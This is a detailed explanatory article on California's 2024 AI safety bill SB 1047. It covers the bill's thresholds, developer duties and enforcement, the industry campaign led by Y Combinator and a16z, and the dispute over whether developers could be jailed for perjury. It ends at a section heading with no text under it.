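# The 2024 industry campaign against California's AI safety bill, SB 1047

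## What the bill would have required

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to plan and test for catastrophic harms, take reasonable care against them, and answer to the state Attorney General if they failed to. Both houses of the Legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In the months before the veto, venture capital firms, technology trade associations and several AI companies campaigned against it. Much of the dispute was about what the bill said, which is hard to settle because legislators amended the text ten times between March and late August.

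### Origins and sponsors

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. He had published an outline, SB 294, in September 2023. Under the outline, his office said in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, AI companies would test their most advanced models, tell the state how they planned to respond to any dangers they found, and be liable for damage from foreseeable risks. The law firm Akin noted in *California Senate Bill 294* that the outline did not define the "frontier" models it covered. MeriTalk SLG, a news site on government technology, reported that Wiener planned to gather comments over the autumn and move a full bill in January.

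Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. In his press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, he promised that the bill's duties would not apply to "startups developing less potent models". Opponents disputed that promise for the rest of the year.

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and its "sponsors" are usually outside organisations that ask for it and work to get it passed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, lists three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the nonprofit behind a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice, now called Encode,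 is a youth-led group. Economic Security California Action was worried that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the computing power that smaller firms needed. The spring versions of the bill therefore required cloud companies and model developers to publish uniform prices. The final text omits this requirement, and its numbering skips from section 22604 to section 22606.

### Which models it covered

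Training an AI model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOPs), and their total is used to measure how much computation went into the model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version sent to Newsom, defined a new model as a "covered model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices on the day training began. The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of that cost. A company that trained an existing covered model further on a very large scale, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model.

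The bill's threshold was 10^26 operations of training computation. A data centre performing 10^20 operations per second, the minimum capacity covered by the bill's "know your customer" rules, would take nearly twelve days to reach that total at full capacity, and longer in practice because real training runs fall well short of full capacity. In April 2024 Wiener told the Senate committee that the largest models so far had probably used about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. He argued that performance rises fairly predictably with training computation, and that safety tests on existing models had shown warning signs but no catastrophic abilities, so checks should begin with the next tenfold increase. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same figure to decide which developers had to report to the federal government.

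A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that any numerical threshold would be obsolete within a year, and that size is a poor proxy for danger because a small malicious model can do more harm than a large, careful one. The final bill partly addressed the first objection by requiring a state agency to reset the computing threshold every year from 2027. It did not address the second, since no regulation could have extended the bill to a newly trained model that cost less than $100 million, however dangerous the model was.

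The cost condition was added later. The version of 20 March had only the computing threshold and an alternative test, which covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. A cheap model could therefore be covered if it performed well enough. Wiener and Encode Justice were already quoting the $100 million figure in April, but as a description of what such models cost. It was a legal condition in the text of 5 June 2024. The official bill history, as copied by the tracking site Legiplex, lists amendments by Wiener in the Assembly on that date.

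The bill's two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, imply a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. Once computing became cheaper than that, a model could exceed 10^26 operations and still cost too little to be covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection anticipated this in its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and noted that only the Legislature could lower the dollar figure.

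### Critical harm

Everything the bill asked of developers referred to a short list of catastrophes that it called critical harms:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with mass casualties as the result;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
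- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count, so a developer would not have been in breach if its chatbot repeated a public chemistry textbook. The definition excluded discriminatory hiring software, fraud and faked images, which many other AI bills covered that year, unless they caused harm on this scale.

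Some supporters thought the bill's damage threshold was too high. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, told the Senate committee that the $500 million figure was "remarkably high" and that a developer could hardly estimate damage that precisely in preliminary testing. It asked Wiener to drop the figure for cyberattacks and autonomous crime, but he kept it.

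### What developers had to do

The duties began before training did. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers, and had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting training and stopping every copy under its own control. Opponents called this a kill switch, and so did the Senate committee's staff in April. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, the central document of the whole scheme. The protocol had to set out:

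- the safeguards the developer would use;
- the tests that would show whether the model, or modified versions of it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down.

The bill would have required a company's safety protocol to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. Senior staff would have had to take responsibility for compliance. The company would also have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send that copy to the Attorney General, who could have asked for the full version.

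Before releasing the model, or using it in-house for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer would have had to test whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records that would let third parties repeat the tests. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model.

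"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, and it replaced "reasonable assurance" in the bill in August. To decide whether a developer had met the standard, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it had followed that protocol, how the protocol compared with those of rivals with similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Developers would not have needed official approval before releasing a model. They would have judged for themselves whether they had taken reasonable care, and the state could have contested that judgement afterwards.

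The Senate committee's staff argued that the testing requirement added little, since seven leading companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their systems internally and externally before release. The comparison is fair for the content of the tests. But under a voluntary pledge each company decides how much testing is enough, while SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General challenge that decision in court.

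Within 30 days of releasing a model, and every year after that, the developer would have had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. Earlier versions of the bill required a certification under penalty of perjury. From 1 January 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor each year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report. It would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

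The bill would also have prohibited developers from stopping employees who wanted to tell the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about a breach of the law or an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from retaliating against those who did. These protections would have covered contractors and unpaid safety advisers, and would have applied to warnings about models too small for the bill's other requirements.

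### Enforcement and new public bodies

The Attorney General would have been the bill's main enforcer and could sue in civil court. The largest penalties were tied to a model's computing cost, at up to 10 per cent for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for a later one. For a model just over the threshold, those penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million. They applied only where a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. In other cases, the Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance. A court could also award damages, including punitive damages, so a company might pay more than these percentages after a catastrophe.

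The bill originally proposed a Frontier Model Division, a state office that would have reviewed developers' certifications and issued safety guidance. The August amendments removed the division and left a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, but the final version would have commissioned only a design for the cluster, and only if the Legislature funded it.

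### From introduction to veto

A California bill that starts in the Senate goes first to the policy committees for its subject, which can amend it. The Appropriations Committee then considers its cost to the state and may hold it on a "suspense file" before deciding. If the full Senate passes the bill in a floor vote, the Assembly repeats the process with its own committees. If the Assembly amends the bill, the Senate votes on whether to accept the changes (concurrence). The governor then signs or vetoes it. Newsom had until 30 September, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2024), and acted on 29 September.

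| Date (2024) | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduction in the Senate | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Senate floor | 32–1 |
| 5 June | Wiener's amendments in the Assembly | $100 million test in the text |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0, with amendments |
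| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1, with amendments |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3, with major amendments |
| 28 August | Assembly floor | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate concurrence | 30–9 |
| 9 September | Delivery to the governor | |
| 29 September | Veto | |

The last two floor counts come from the official history. Wiener's press releases, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, gave 49–15 and 29–9, and both sets of figures are in circulation. On either count, the opposition came late, with no committee member voting against the bill before July.

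The text of SB 1047 kept changing, so a claim about the bill can only be judged against the version in print at the time. In the spring versions, a developer could escape most of the duties by determining, before training, that its model would have no hazardous capability. The Chamber of Commerce coalition called this a "perpetual catch-22" in its best-known early objection. It argued that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet and, on its reading of the bill, nobody could train one without first making the determination. The Senate committee's staff replied in April that the bill only asked developers to determine whether they could rule the danger out, and let them train under safeguards if they could not. The staff were right about the wording. In June, though, the Assembly privacy committee quoted the objection with approval, called the provision confusing, and removed it. The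 amended text of 20 June gave every developer of a covered model the same duties, with no exemption to apply for, so by July the objection no longer applied.

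## How the opposition formed, February to July 2024

### Trade associations in the Senate

Technology trade associations opposed SB 1047 from the month Wiener introduced it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024). One of them, Chamber of Progress (2024), wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March, complaining that the bill would make developers engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". The group also argued that the bill shielded established companies from new rivals by giving special treatment to the largest existing models and to models built on them. It praised only CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster.

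The California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber (2024), followed on 26 March with a longer letter for a coalition of eight organisations. They included TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), and groups for manufacturers and advertisers. The coalition wanted California to leave the matter to the federal government. President Biden's executive order already required developers of the riskiest models to share safety test results with the federal government, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was writing guidelines for such tests. The coalition argued that a separate state scheme would confuse developers and encourage them to move to other states. It also wanted the law to regulate dangerous uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and to hold the user who intended harm liable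 instead of the developer.

None of this lost Wiener any votes in committee. On 6 May, the Appropriations Committee voted 7–0 to put the bill on its suspense file, a procedural step, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). The full Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May.

One likely reason is that the opposition looked narrow. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff listed Chamber of Progress and the CalChamber coalition against the bill, and "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" in favour. A senator reading that summary had little reason to think the whole technology industry objected. The request to wait for federal action was also a weak argument to make to state legislators, since Congress had passed nothing on the subject and a federal agency's guidelines would be voluntary.

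Wiener also amended the bill on 20 March and on 8, 16 and 30 April. The April amendments turned the "positive safety determination", a finding before training that excused a developer from most duties, into an optional "limited duty exemption". In a second coalition letter, dated 8 May, SIIA (2024) and nine other organisations called the change "a distinction without a difference", because the definition was the same and a developer without the exemption had the same duties as before. But the coalition had dropped its "catch-22" objection, which suggests that the change was more than a matter of wording. Most of the letter's other text repeated the March letter. The main addition, aimed at the Appropriations Committee, was the argument that the bill would cost the state tens of millions of dollars in a difficult budget year and drive away future tax revenue.

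Few people outside Sacramento were following the bill. Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and his colleague Derrick Harris wrote in *California's Senate Bill 1047* (2024), introducing a podcast on 6 June, that it "wasn't garnering much attention" before the 32–1 vote. The trade associations had made most of the arguments that the campaign would use all summer, but they had done so in letters to committees. They had not brought in startup founders, whom Bay Area legislators would find harder to ignore.

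### The first alarms online

Opposition from people who build AI products began online. The advocacy group Alliance for the Future and the startup Context Fund were among the first to warn about the bill, in April and May. From the New World, an opponent's newsletter, said in early July that it had "raised red flags" two months earlier about a bill that would "intentionally destroy" startups and open-source AI. The bill also proposed public computing power for startups, which is hard to reconcile with an intent to destroy them.

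Chris Lengerich, the founder of Context Fund, gave a more measured account, telling Bloomberg Law that he and others had talked to Wiener's office early on and went public when they felt that the changes did not meet their concerns. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, cited Context Fund's analysis of the bill in an August letter urging Newsom to veto the bill. Partners at a16z joined the criticism in May, as did engineers who call themselves effective accelerationists and believe that AI should not be feared or regulated.

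Wiener answered on 20 May, the day before the Senate floor vote. Wiener (2024), in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, replied to what he called a "flurry of posts on social media". He denied that he was rushing the bill, since more than three months remained for amendments. He listed three stricter ideas that he had rejected:

- automatic liability for any damage a model caused;
- a state licence for releasing a model;
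- a right for members of the public to sue developers.

He also agreed with some critics that the current wording might burden smaller developers and academics whom he meant to leave alone. He wrote that he was considering new definitions of covered models and their derivatives.

Wiener held a town hall on 30 May and a roundtable with startup founders. At the town hall, Ari Kagan, an AI consultant who worked with him, tried to reassure the audience that enforcement would be "extremely light-touch", because the Attorney General only had the capacity to pursue extraordinarily important cases. That may have calmed some founders, but it was an awkward defence of a safety law because it implied that many breaches would go unpunished. Wiener promised further changes on open-source models, and on 5 June he added the $100 million cost condition to the bill.

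The opposition continued after the concessions. Bloomberg Law reported that Newsom had recently signalled he would veto any bill that overregulated AI. Opponents therefore had reason to keep going even if they expected to lose in the Legislature.

### Startups and investors join in

The campaign grew quickly in June. By 7 June the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and many startups, had published an open letter arguing that the bill would penalise companies for releasing open models. Chamber of Progress started an online petition in the week of 17 June. On 19 June a16z published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview with one of its partners, Midha (2024). He said that founders and investors felt "blindsided" by the bill, and asked readers to read it, call their Assembly member and post about it on Twitter.

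Midha was probably right about the mood, but Wiener had been open about the bill. He had published his outline nine months earlier, and he later wrote that Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Airbnb and Dropbox, was among the first organisations he had asked for comments in 2023.

Y Combinator first took a public position on 21 June. *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024), an edition of Politico's California newsletter, reported that it had sent the chairs of the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees a letter signed by more than 140 AI startup founders. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* counted over 140 companies, not founders. The signatories warned that the bill could "gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent". They also objected to vague terms and to liability for what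 others did with their software, and suggested that developers could go to jail, which Wiener called "completely and utterly untrue".

The letter gave legislators objections from startup founders as well as trade associations. Three days earlier, in their analysis for the hearing of 18 June, the staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had described the opponents as "a variety of industry trade associations". The staff themselves considered the bill's duties the "bare minimum" Californians should expect from the industry. The founders came from Y Combinator, where about half the startups worked on AI. Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, called the letter a "grassroots letter" that had come together in under 48 hours. The speed shows that founders were willing to sign, but not how many had read the amended text, which the Legislature had published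 only the day before, on 20 June.

Proponents could cite a poll in which 77 per cent of likely voters supported the bill. That figure also deserves some caution, because David Binder Research conducted the poll for the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm sponsored the bill.

By the end of June a16z had also set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives. *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, a Transformer newsletter article critical of the campaign, reported that the site claimed the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". Fortune (2024) reported that the firm also published its own open letter, predicting that the bill would stifle open-source AI and have a "chilling effect" on investment and small businesses. Wiener told the magazine in mid-July that he had not appreciated "how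 toxic the division is", and compared the two camps to the Jets and Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*.

### "Little Tech"

Lowe said that Y Combinator's signatories represented "Little Tech", which implied that small companies would bear the burden even if the bill named large developers. Midha said that large companies have lawyers and lobbyists who can shape the definitions in a new law, while startups and academics must accept the result. He called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that dominant companies were using regulation to keep rivals out.

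The dominant companies did not like the bill in July, though they should have if it would entrench them. Transformer pointed out that no large technology company had publicly supported it. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis listed IBM as opposed, Google as opposed unless amended, and Meta as having "concerns". Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all either lobbied against the bill directly or belonged to an association that did, though a member need not share its association's view. Transformer named Chamber of Progress as one of these associations, which weakened the group's argument, made since March, that the bill would entrench incumbents.

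Transformer also reported that Y Combinator and a16z both owned stakes in OpenAI, one of the large developers the bill was most likely to cover. Because both firms also backed many small companies, these stakes do not show which investments led them to oppose the bill.

The investments a16z described are a better guide to its interest. In its letter of 2 August, a16z (2024) said it had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, several of which had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. Companies with that much money for training are young, but they are not little in the way that most Y Combinator founders' companies were. The slogan covered both kinds of company, although the bill's direct duties could plausibly have applied only to the richer ones.

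The smaller startups had a different worry. Many of them built products on models that companies such as Meta gave away. If liability led Meta to stop releasing its models, these startups would lose their supply, even though the bill placed no duties on them. Supporters who replied only that the bill exempted startups did not address this concern.

### Wiener and a16z exchange letters

On 1 July, the day before the Assembly Judiciary Committee's hearing, Wiener wrote to the leaders of Y Combinator and a16z. In the letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), he rejected three claims as false: that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee harm, that the bill would effectively ban open-source releases, and that companies would leave California because the law applied only to developers located there. He also complained that neither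 firm had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill.

The July letter itself misstated when the Attorney General could sue. Wiener wrote that the Attorney General could do so only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". He had explained in his May letter that the Attorney General could also act before any harm, by proving an imminent threat to public safety. A founder who relied on the July letter would not have known about this narrow power.

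Jaikumar Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, replied on 2 August with 14 pages of legal argument. Pirate Wires (2024) described the reply as one of many op-eds, white papers and open letters against the bill published within days. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 6 August to warn that the bill could harm the state's economy and America's lead in AI.

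Ramaswamy offered no alternative wording. He came closest to a specific request when he urged Wiener to reconsider the certification under penalty of perjury, which Wiener removed later that month. The lack of a counter-proposal is less surprising given that Midha had called in June for "zero liability at the model layer". Amendments could make the bill clearer or lighter, but none could meet that demand, because the bill's whole purpose was to give duties to model developers. In an interview with Lawfare, Wiener distinguished critics who engaged constructively from some people at a16z who, he said, had spread "fear tactics and misinformation".

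### Whether companies would leave California

Y Combinator made the relocation argument most plainly in its letter, which said that companies outside California "will be free from this burden as written" and that the bill therefore created a massive incentive to leave. Wiener replied that the bill, like the state's privacy laws, applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered. A company could avoid the bill only by giving up customers in what he called the world's fifth-largest economy.

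Ramaswamy objected that the bill's text contained no such rule. He wrote that it could cover a developer that did not do business in California, deal with Californians or have any other link to the state. Wiener had cited no clause for his reading, and his comparison with California's main privacy statute was imperfect, because that statute says expressly that it covers companies that do business in the state. A similar sentence in SB 1047 would have settled much of the dispute.

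Without that sentence, a court would have had to decide how far the law reached. Ramaswamy cited the presumption that a state's laws apply only within its borders, and concluded that developers could avoid the bill by moving. But a developer that moved and still offered its model to customers in California would probably have faced the duties attached to release, because it would have been acting in California even if it had trained the model in Texas. Moving might have relieved it of the duties that began before training, such as protecting the model against theft, because it might have carried out all of that work elsewhere.

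The evidence that companies would move was thin. Ramaswamy noted that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs. He also pointed to Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which had moved their headquarters to Texas, and to Apple, which was building a campus in North Carolina. These cases suggest that California is an expensive or unwelcoming place for offices, and the newspaper headline he cited attributed Hewlett Packard Enterprise's move to saving costs and recruiting talent. But they are weak evidence of how companies would respond to a rule that depended on where they sold their products rather than where they had offices. Wiener had answered that earlier predictions of an exodus, over privacy and climate rules, had not come true. Bay Area companies also still attracted more than half of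 the world's venture funding for AI startups in 2023, over $27 billion, according to Bloomberg Law.

Ramaswamy's more relevant examples came from Europe, where Apple and Meta had announced that they would hold back some AI products because of regulation. Apple objected to a competition law rather than a safety law, but both cases show that a company may withhold a product from a large market to avoid its rules. Developers might therefore stay where they were and keep their newest models from Californian users, which is a different danger from the one in Y Combinator's letter.

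### Interstate commerce

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Courts have inferred that this power also limits what states may do on their own, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Under the Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Pike v. Bruce Church*, courts can strike down even a state law that treats local and outside businesses alike if its burden on interstate trade clearly outweighs its local benefits.

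Ramaswamy argued that SB 1047 failed this test. He called its burdens "tremendous" and its benefits to California "essentially nil", because federal law already made it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. But those laws punish attackers, while the bill would have required developers to take precautions that might stop attackers from getting help from their models. A court weighing the bill's benefits would have had to consider that difference.

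He also cited *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) to show that most of the justices still accept the balancing test. He did not mention that California won the case. The Court rejected a challenge to the state's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, although nearly all the pork sold in California came from elsewhere. Wiener read SB 1047 as working in a similar way, by setting conditions for doing business in the state and applying them to everyone. The precedent would have helped California, though the bill's duties began before an out-of-state company trained a model, earlier than a ban on sales would apply.

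The constitutional argument was also in tension with the argument about relocation. On a single page of his letter, Ramaswamy claimed both that the bill unlawfully burdened interstate commerce and that it would not regulate developers outside California at all. A lawyer may argue both in case one fails, but they are hard to reconcile as predictions of what the law would do, because the more easily developers could escape the bill by moving, the less it would have burdened companies in other states.

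### China

The CalChamber coalition had raised the foreign threat in March, without naming a country. It argued that the bill would hamper companies in California and so slow the development of AI that could protect people against dangerous models built beyond the state's control. Midha put it more strongly in June, calling the bill "asymmetric warfare against ourselves" while adversaries kept innovating. Ramaswamy cited a *New York Times* report that Chinese companies were closing the gap with American ones, and said this was the worst time for new burdens.

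The report supports the claim that the race was close. Whether SB 1047 would have changed the outcome of the race depends on how much it would have slowed American developers, and neither Midha nor Ramaswamy offered an estimate. Wiener did not discuss China in his July letter, but two of his points are relevant. The largest laboratories had already promised to do safety testing, so the bill might have added little delay. And on his reading, a Chinese company doing business in California would have had the same duties as an American one. The risk was more serious for open models, where the fear was that American companies would stop releasing them and only foreign developers would continue.

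### Vague terms

Opponents complained about vague language throughout the campaign, and some of their complaints were better than others. Y Combinator warned that courts could apply the bill to "even pedestrian software", and Ramaswamy objected that its definition of artificial intelligence left words such as "outputs" and "environments" undefined. The definition was broad, but a program also had to pass the thresholds for computing power and cost before its developer had any duties, and no ordinary program came near them. Wiener said that the definition followed the one in Biden's executive order, and that legislators had worked with European officials to match it to the EU's AI law.

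The trade associations had found more serious gaps in the spring. Developers could not have known in advance which models the performance test in the early version of the bill would cover, and the bill required reports of "unsafe" behaviour by a model without defining the word. The final bill dropped the performance test and narrowed the reporting duty. Midha had asked in June whether the $100 million should include salaries, data and earlier training runs, and the final bill counted only the cost of the computing power used for training.

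Ramaswamy's best example was "reasonable assurance", the standard that a developer's safety protocol had to meet. The bill specified only that this did not mean full or practical certainty, so developers had to guess how much assurance was enough. Wiener had argued in May that words like "reasonable" made the law clearer, because developers already owed the public reasonable care under California's general negligence law and the bill spelled out what that involved. But "reasonable assurance" was not the standard used in negligence law. In August he replaced it with "reasonable care", which still leaves a great deal to a court's judgement but is a standard courts have long experience of applying.

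## The claim that developers could go to jail

Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* quoted a passage from Y Combinator's letter of 21 June that also raised the prospect of prison. The signatories wrote that developers often cannot predict everything people will do with a model, and that the people who misuse it should be responsible for that misuse. They added that a penalty of perjury would mean developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". They said no other product in the world faced such a standard of liability.

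Two days earlier, a16z had published several versions of the claim on one page, an interview with Midha. According to the introduction, "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the proposed state agency could put a developer in jail for perjury. Further down, the interviewer said the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers". Midha went further, objecting to criminal liability "when downstream users do something bad" and saying that no rational founder or researcher would "risk jail time or financial ruin" to advance AI. The introduction was roughly right about the law, but Midha's answer was much closer to Y Combinator's version.

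Other opponents made the claim too. The *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, published by the free-market think tank R Street, warned that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models, and could face criminal liability for actions beyond their control. *Block SB 1047*, published by From the New World, cited a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate that the bill's expansion of felony perjury would lead to hundreds of thousands of dollars in county jail costs. The Legislature therefore treated jail as a possible outcome, but the estimate did not settle what conduct would amount to perjury, which was the point in dispute.

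### What an officer would have sworn to

The perjury provision was not a late addition. The California Legislature's summary of the 8 April text already noted that the bill would expand the crime. On 19 June, when a16z published its interview, the version in print was the California Legislature's text of 5 June. Section 22603(f) of that text required a developer to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that it had complied with the bill's safety duties. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign. The certification had to include:

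- the nature and magnitude of any hazardous capabilities the model had or might reasonably have, with the results of the developer's tests;
- an assessment of the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent harm even if the company followed it.

Developers had to file this certification unless they claimed the limited duty exemption, in which case they had to swear to their reasons. The 5 June text also protected a developer that claimed the exemption through a "good faith error", provided it reported the mistake promptly and stopped using the model until it complied. That protection disappeared with the exemption later in June.

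The bill's text of 3 July, to which a16z's lawyers later responded, required a sworn certification within 30 days of a model's release and another every year while the model stayed in use. The officer now had to describe the critical harms that the model "may reasonably cause or enable" and explain how they had checked the company's compliance, including which materials they had reviewed.

Perjury is a felony in California. A prosecutor must prove that a person knowingly made a false and material statement under oath or under penalty of perjury. "Material" means that the falsehood was about something that mattered, so a wrong telephone number for an outside consultant would not be enough. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary critical of the bill's opponents, quoted the standard wording on knowledge, which requires that the defendant "willfully"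 stated that the information was true while knowing it was false.

California's Penal Code also treats an unqualified statement that a person does not know to be true as equivalent to one the person knows to be false, so an officer who signed without checking anything could not safely plead ignorance. Neither Wiener nor a16z mentioned this rule in their letters.

### Where the argument fails

Y Combinator's conclusion needed four steps:

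1. An officer must swear to the state about the harms a model could enable.
2. Those harms include other people's misuse of the model.
3. Nobody can foresee every misuse, so some sworn statements will turn out to be wrong.
4. A sworn statement that turns out to be wrong is perjury.

The bill's text supports the first two steps, and few AI researchers would dispute the third. The last step fails because perjury requires knowing that the sworn statement is false. The letter also overstated the range of people at risk. A senior executive would have had to sign the annual certification, so an engineer who had only built the model would not have sworn to anything.

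In his letter of 1 July, Wiener wrote that perjury means an intentional lie, whether in a tax return or an application for a driving licence. He added that good-faith mistakes, harms that result from a model and incorrect predictions about its performance are not perjury. He called Y Combinator's claim a "scare tactic" and said a16z's milder wording was misleading because the criminal liability applied only to people who deliberately lied to the government.

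Jaikumar Ramaswamy, who wrote a16z's reply of 2 August, conceded most of this. He agreed that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but argued that the precise test is "willfulness", which he defined as being willing to commit the act and knowing the relevant facts. That distinction does little for his case, since an officer who honestly believes a false statement does not know the relevant fact, that it is false. His better argument was that officers, in deciding what to swear to, would have to judge which uncertain risks to include and how to describe them, and might face prosecution for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood".

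Suppose a company tests its model carefully and finds no sign that it could help anyone make a biological weapon, and its chief technology officer swears to that result. A year later, someone uses the model to make one. The officer's forecast was wrong, but it was not perjury, because the officer believed it and reported the tests truthfully. An officer who had sworn flatly that nobody could ever misuse the model would be in a weaker position, because of the rule on unqualified statements. But the bill required an assessment of risk, which an officer could truthfully give as an estimate.

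Now suppose the company's testers had gotten working instructions for a weapon out of the model, and the officer hid that result and swore that the tests had found nothing. The officer would have knowingly made a false statement about a material fact, which is perjury. Neither Y Combinator nor a16z argued that this should be legal.

The hardest case is an officer who knows of a remote risk and leaves it out of the certification. Ramaswamy's phrase "regardless of likelihood" overstates the danger, because the certification covered only harms that the model might "reasonably" cause or enable. Omitting a far-fetched scenario would not make it false. But after a disaster, a prosecutor might think that the model could reasonably have been expected to cause or enable a harm whose risk the officer had judged negligible. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the officer knew the certification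 was false when signing it, which is hard when experts disagree about the odds. According to Brookings, prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove. Brookings also reported a fear that an ambitious prosecutor might use the provision against a developer. That fear seems reasonable after a catastrophe, when even an investigation that ended without charges would be expensive and frightening.

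So a16z's milder claim is true, but barely. The bill did create criminal liability "in some cases", but the phrase left out that these were cases of lying to the state. Garrison Lovely criticised this omission in *Lies and deception*, an article hostile to the firm. His criticism is fair to the interview, though the page's introduction had mentioned misrepresentation and perjury. Y Combinator's claim is false, because nobody could have gone to jail "simply" for failing to anticipate misuse.

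### The fear of signing

The strongest version of the objection applied even if no one went to prison. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that developers would have to swear that they had met unclear requirements. One was to protect a model in ways "appropriate in light of the risks", when leading researchers disagreed about which protections were appropriate. An officer who sincerely believed that the company had complied would not be lying. But swearing to a disputed standard is uncomfortable, and a cautious lawyer would tell the officer to qualify the statement heavily.

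Ramaswamy predicted that lawyers would advise companies to list every conceivable risk, and that the certifications would become less informative as they grew longer. He cited research on financial reporting which found that, beyond a certain point, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. This is a plausible drawback of the perjury provision, and Wiener's assurance that honest people had nothing to fear did not address it. It is a reason to draft the certification better, but it does not show that the bill made mistakes a crime.

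Ramaswamy also wrote that, as far as a16z knew, no government had ever made software developers swear to the risks of their products "even before those products are made commercially available". By the time he wrote, the bill no longer required this. The 5 June text had required developers that claimed the exemption before training to make a sworn statement. Under the 3 July text, the first certification was due only after release.

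Wiener could have eased much of the fear by adding a sentence to the bill exempting reasonable statements made in good faith. Legislators later considered a similar exemption for SB 53, the 2025 bill that followed SB 1047. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 53 described a change that would exempt false or misleading statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

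### Whether the bill added civil liability

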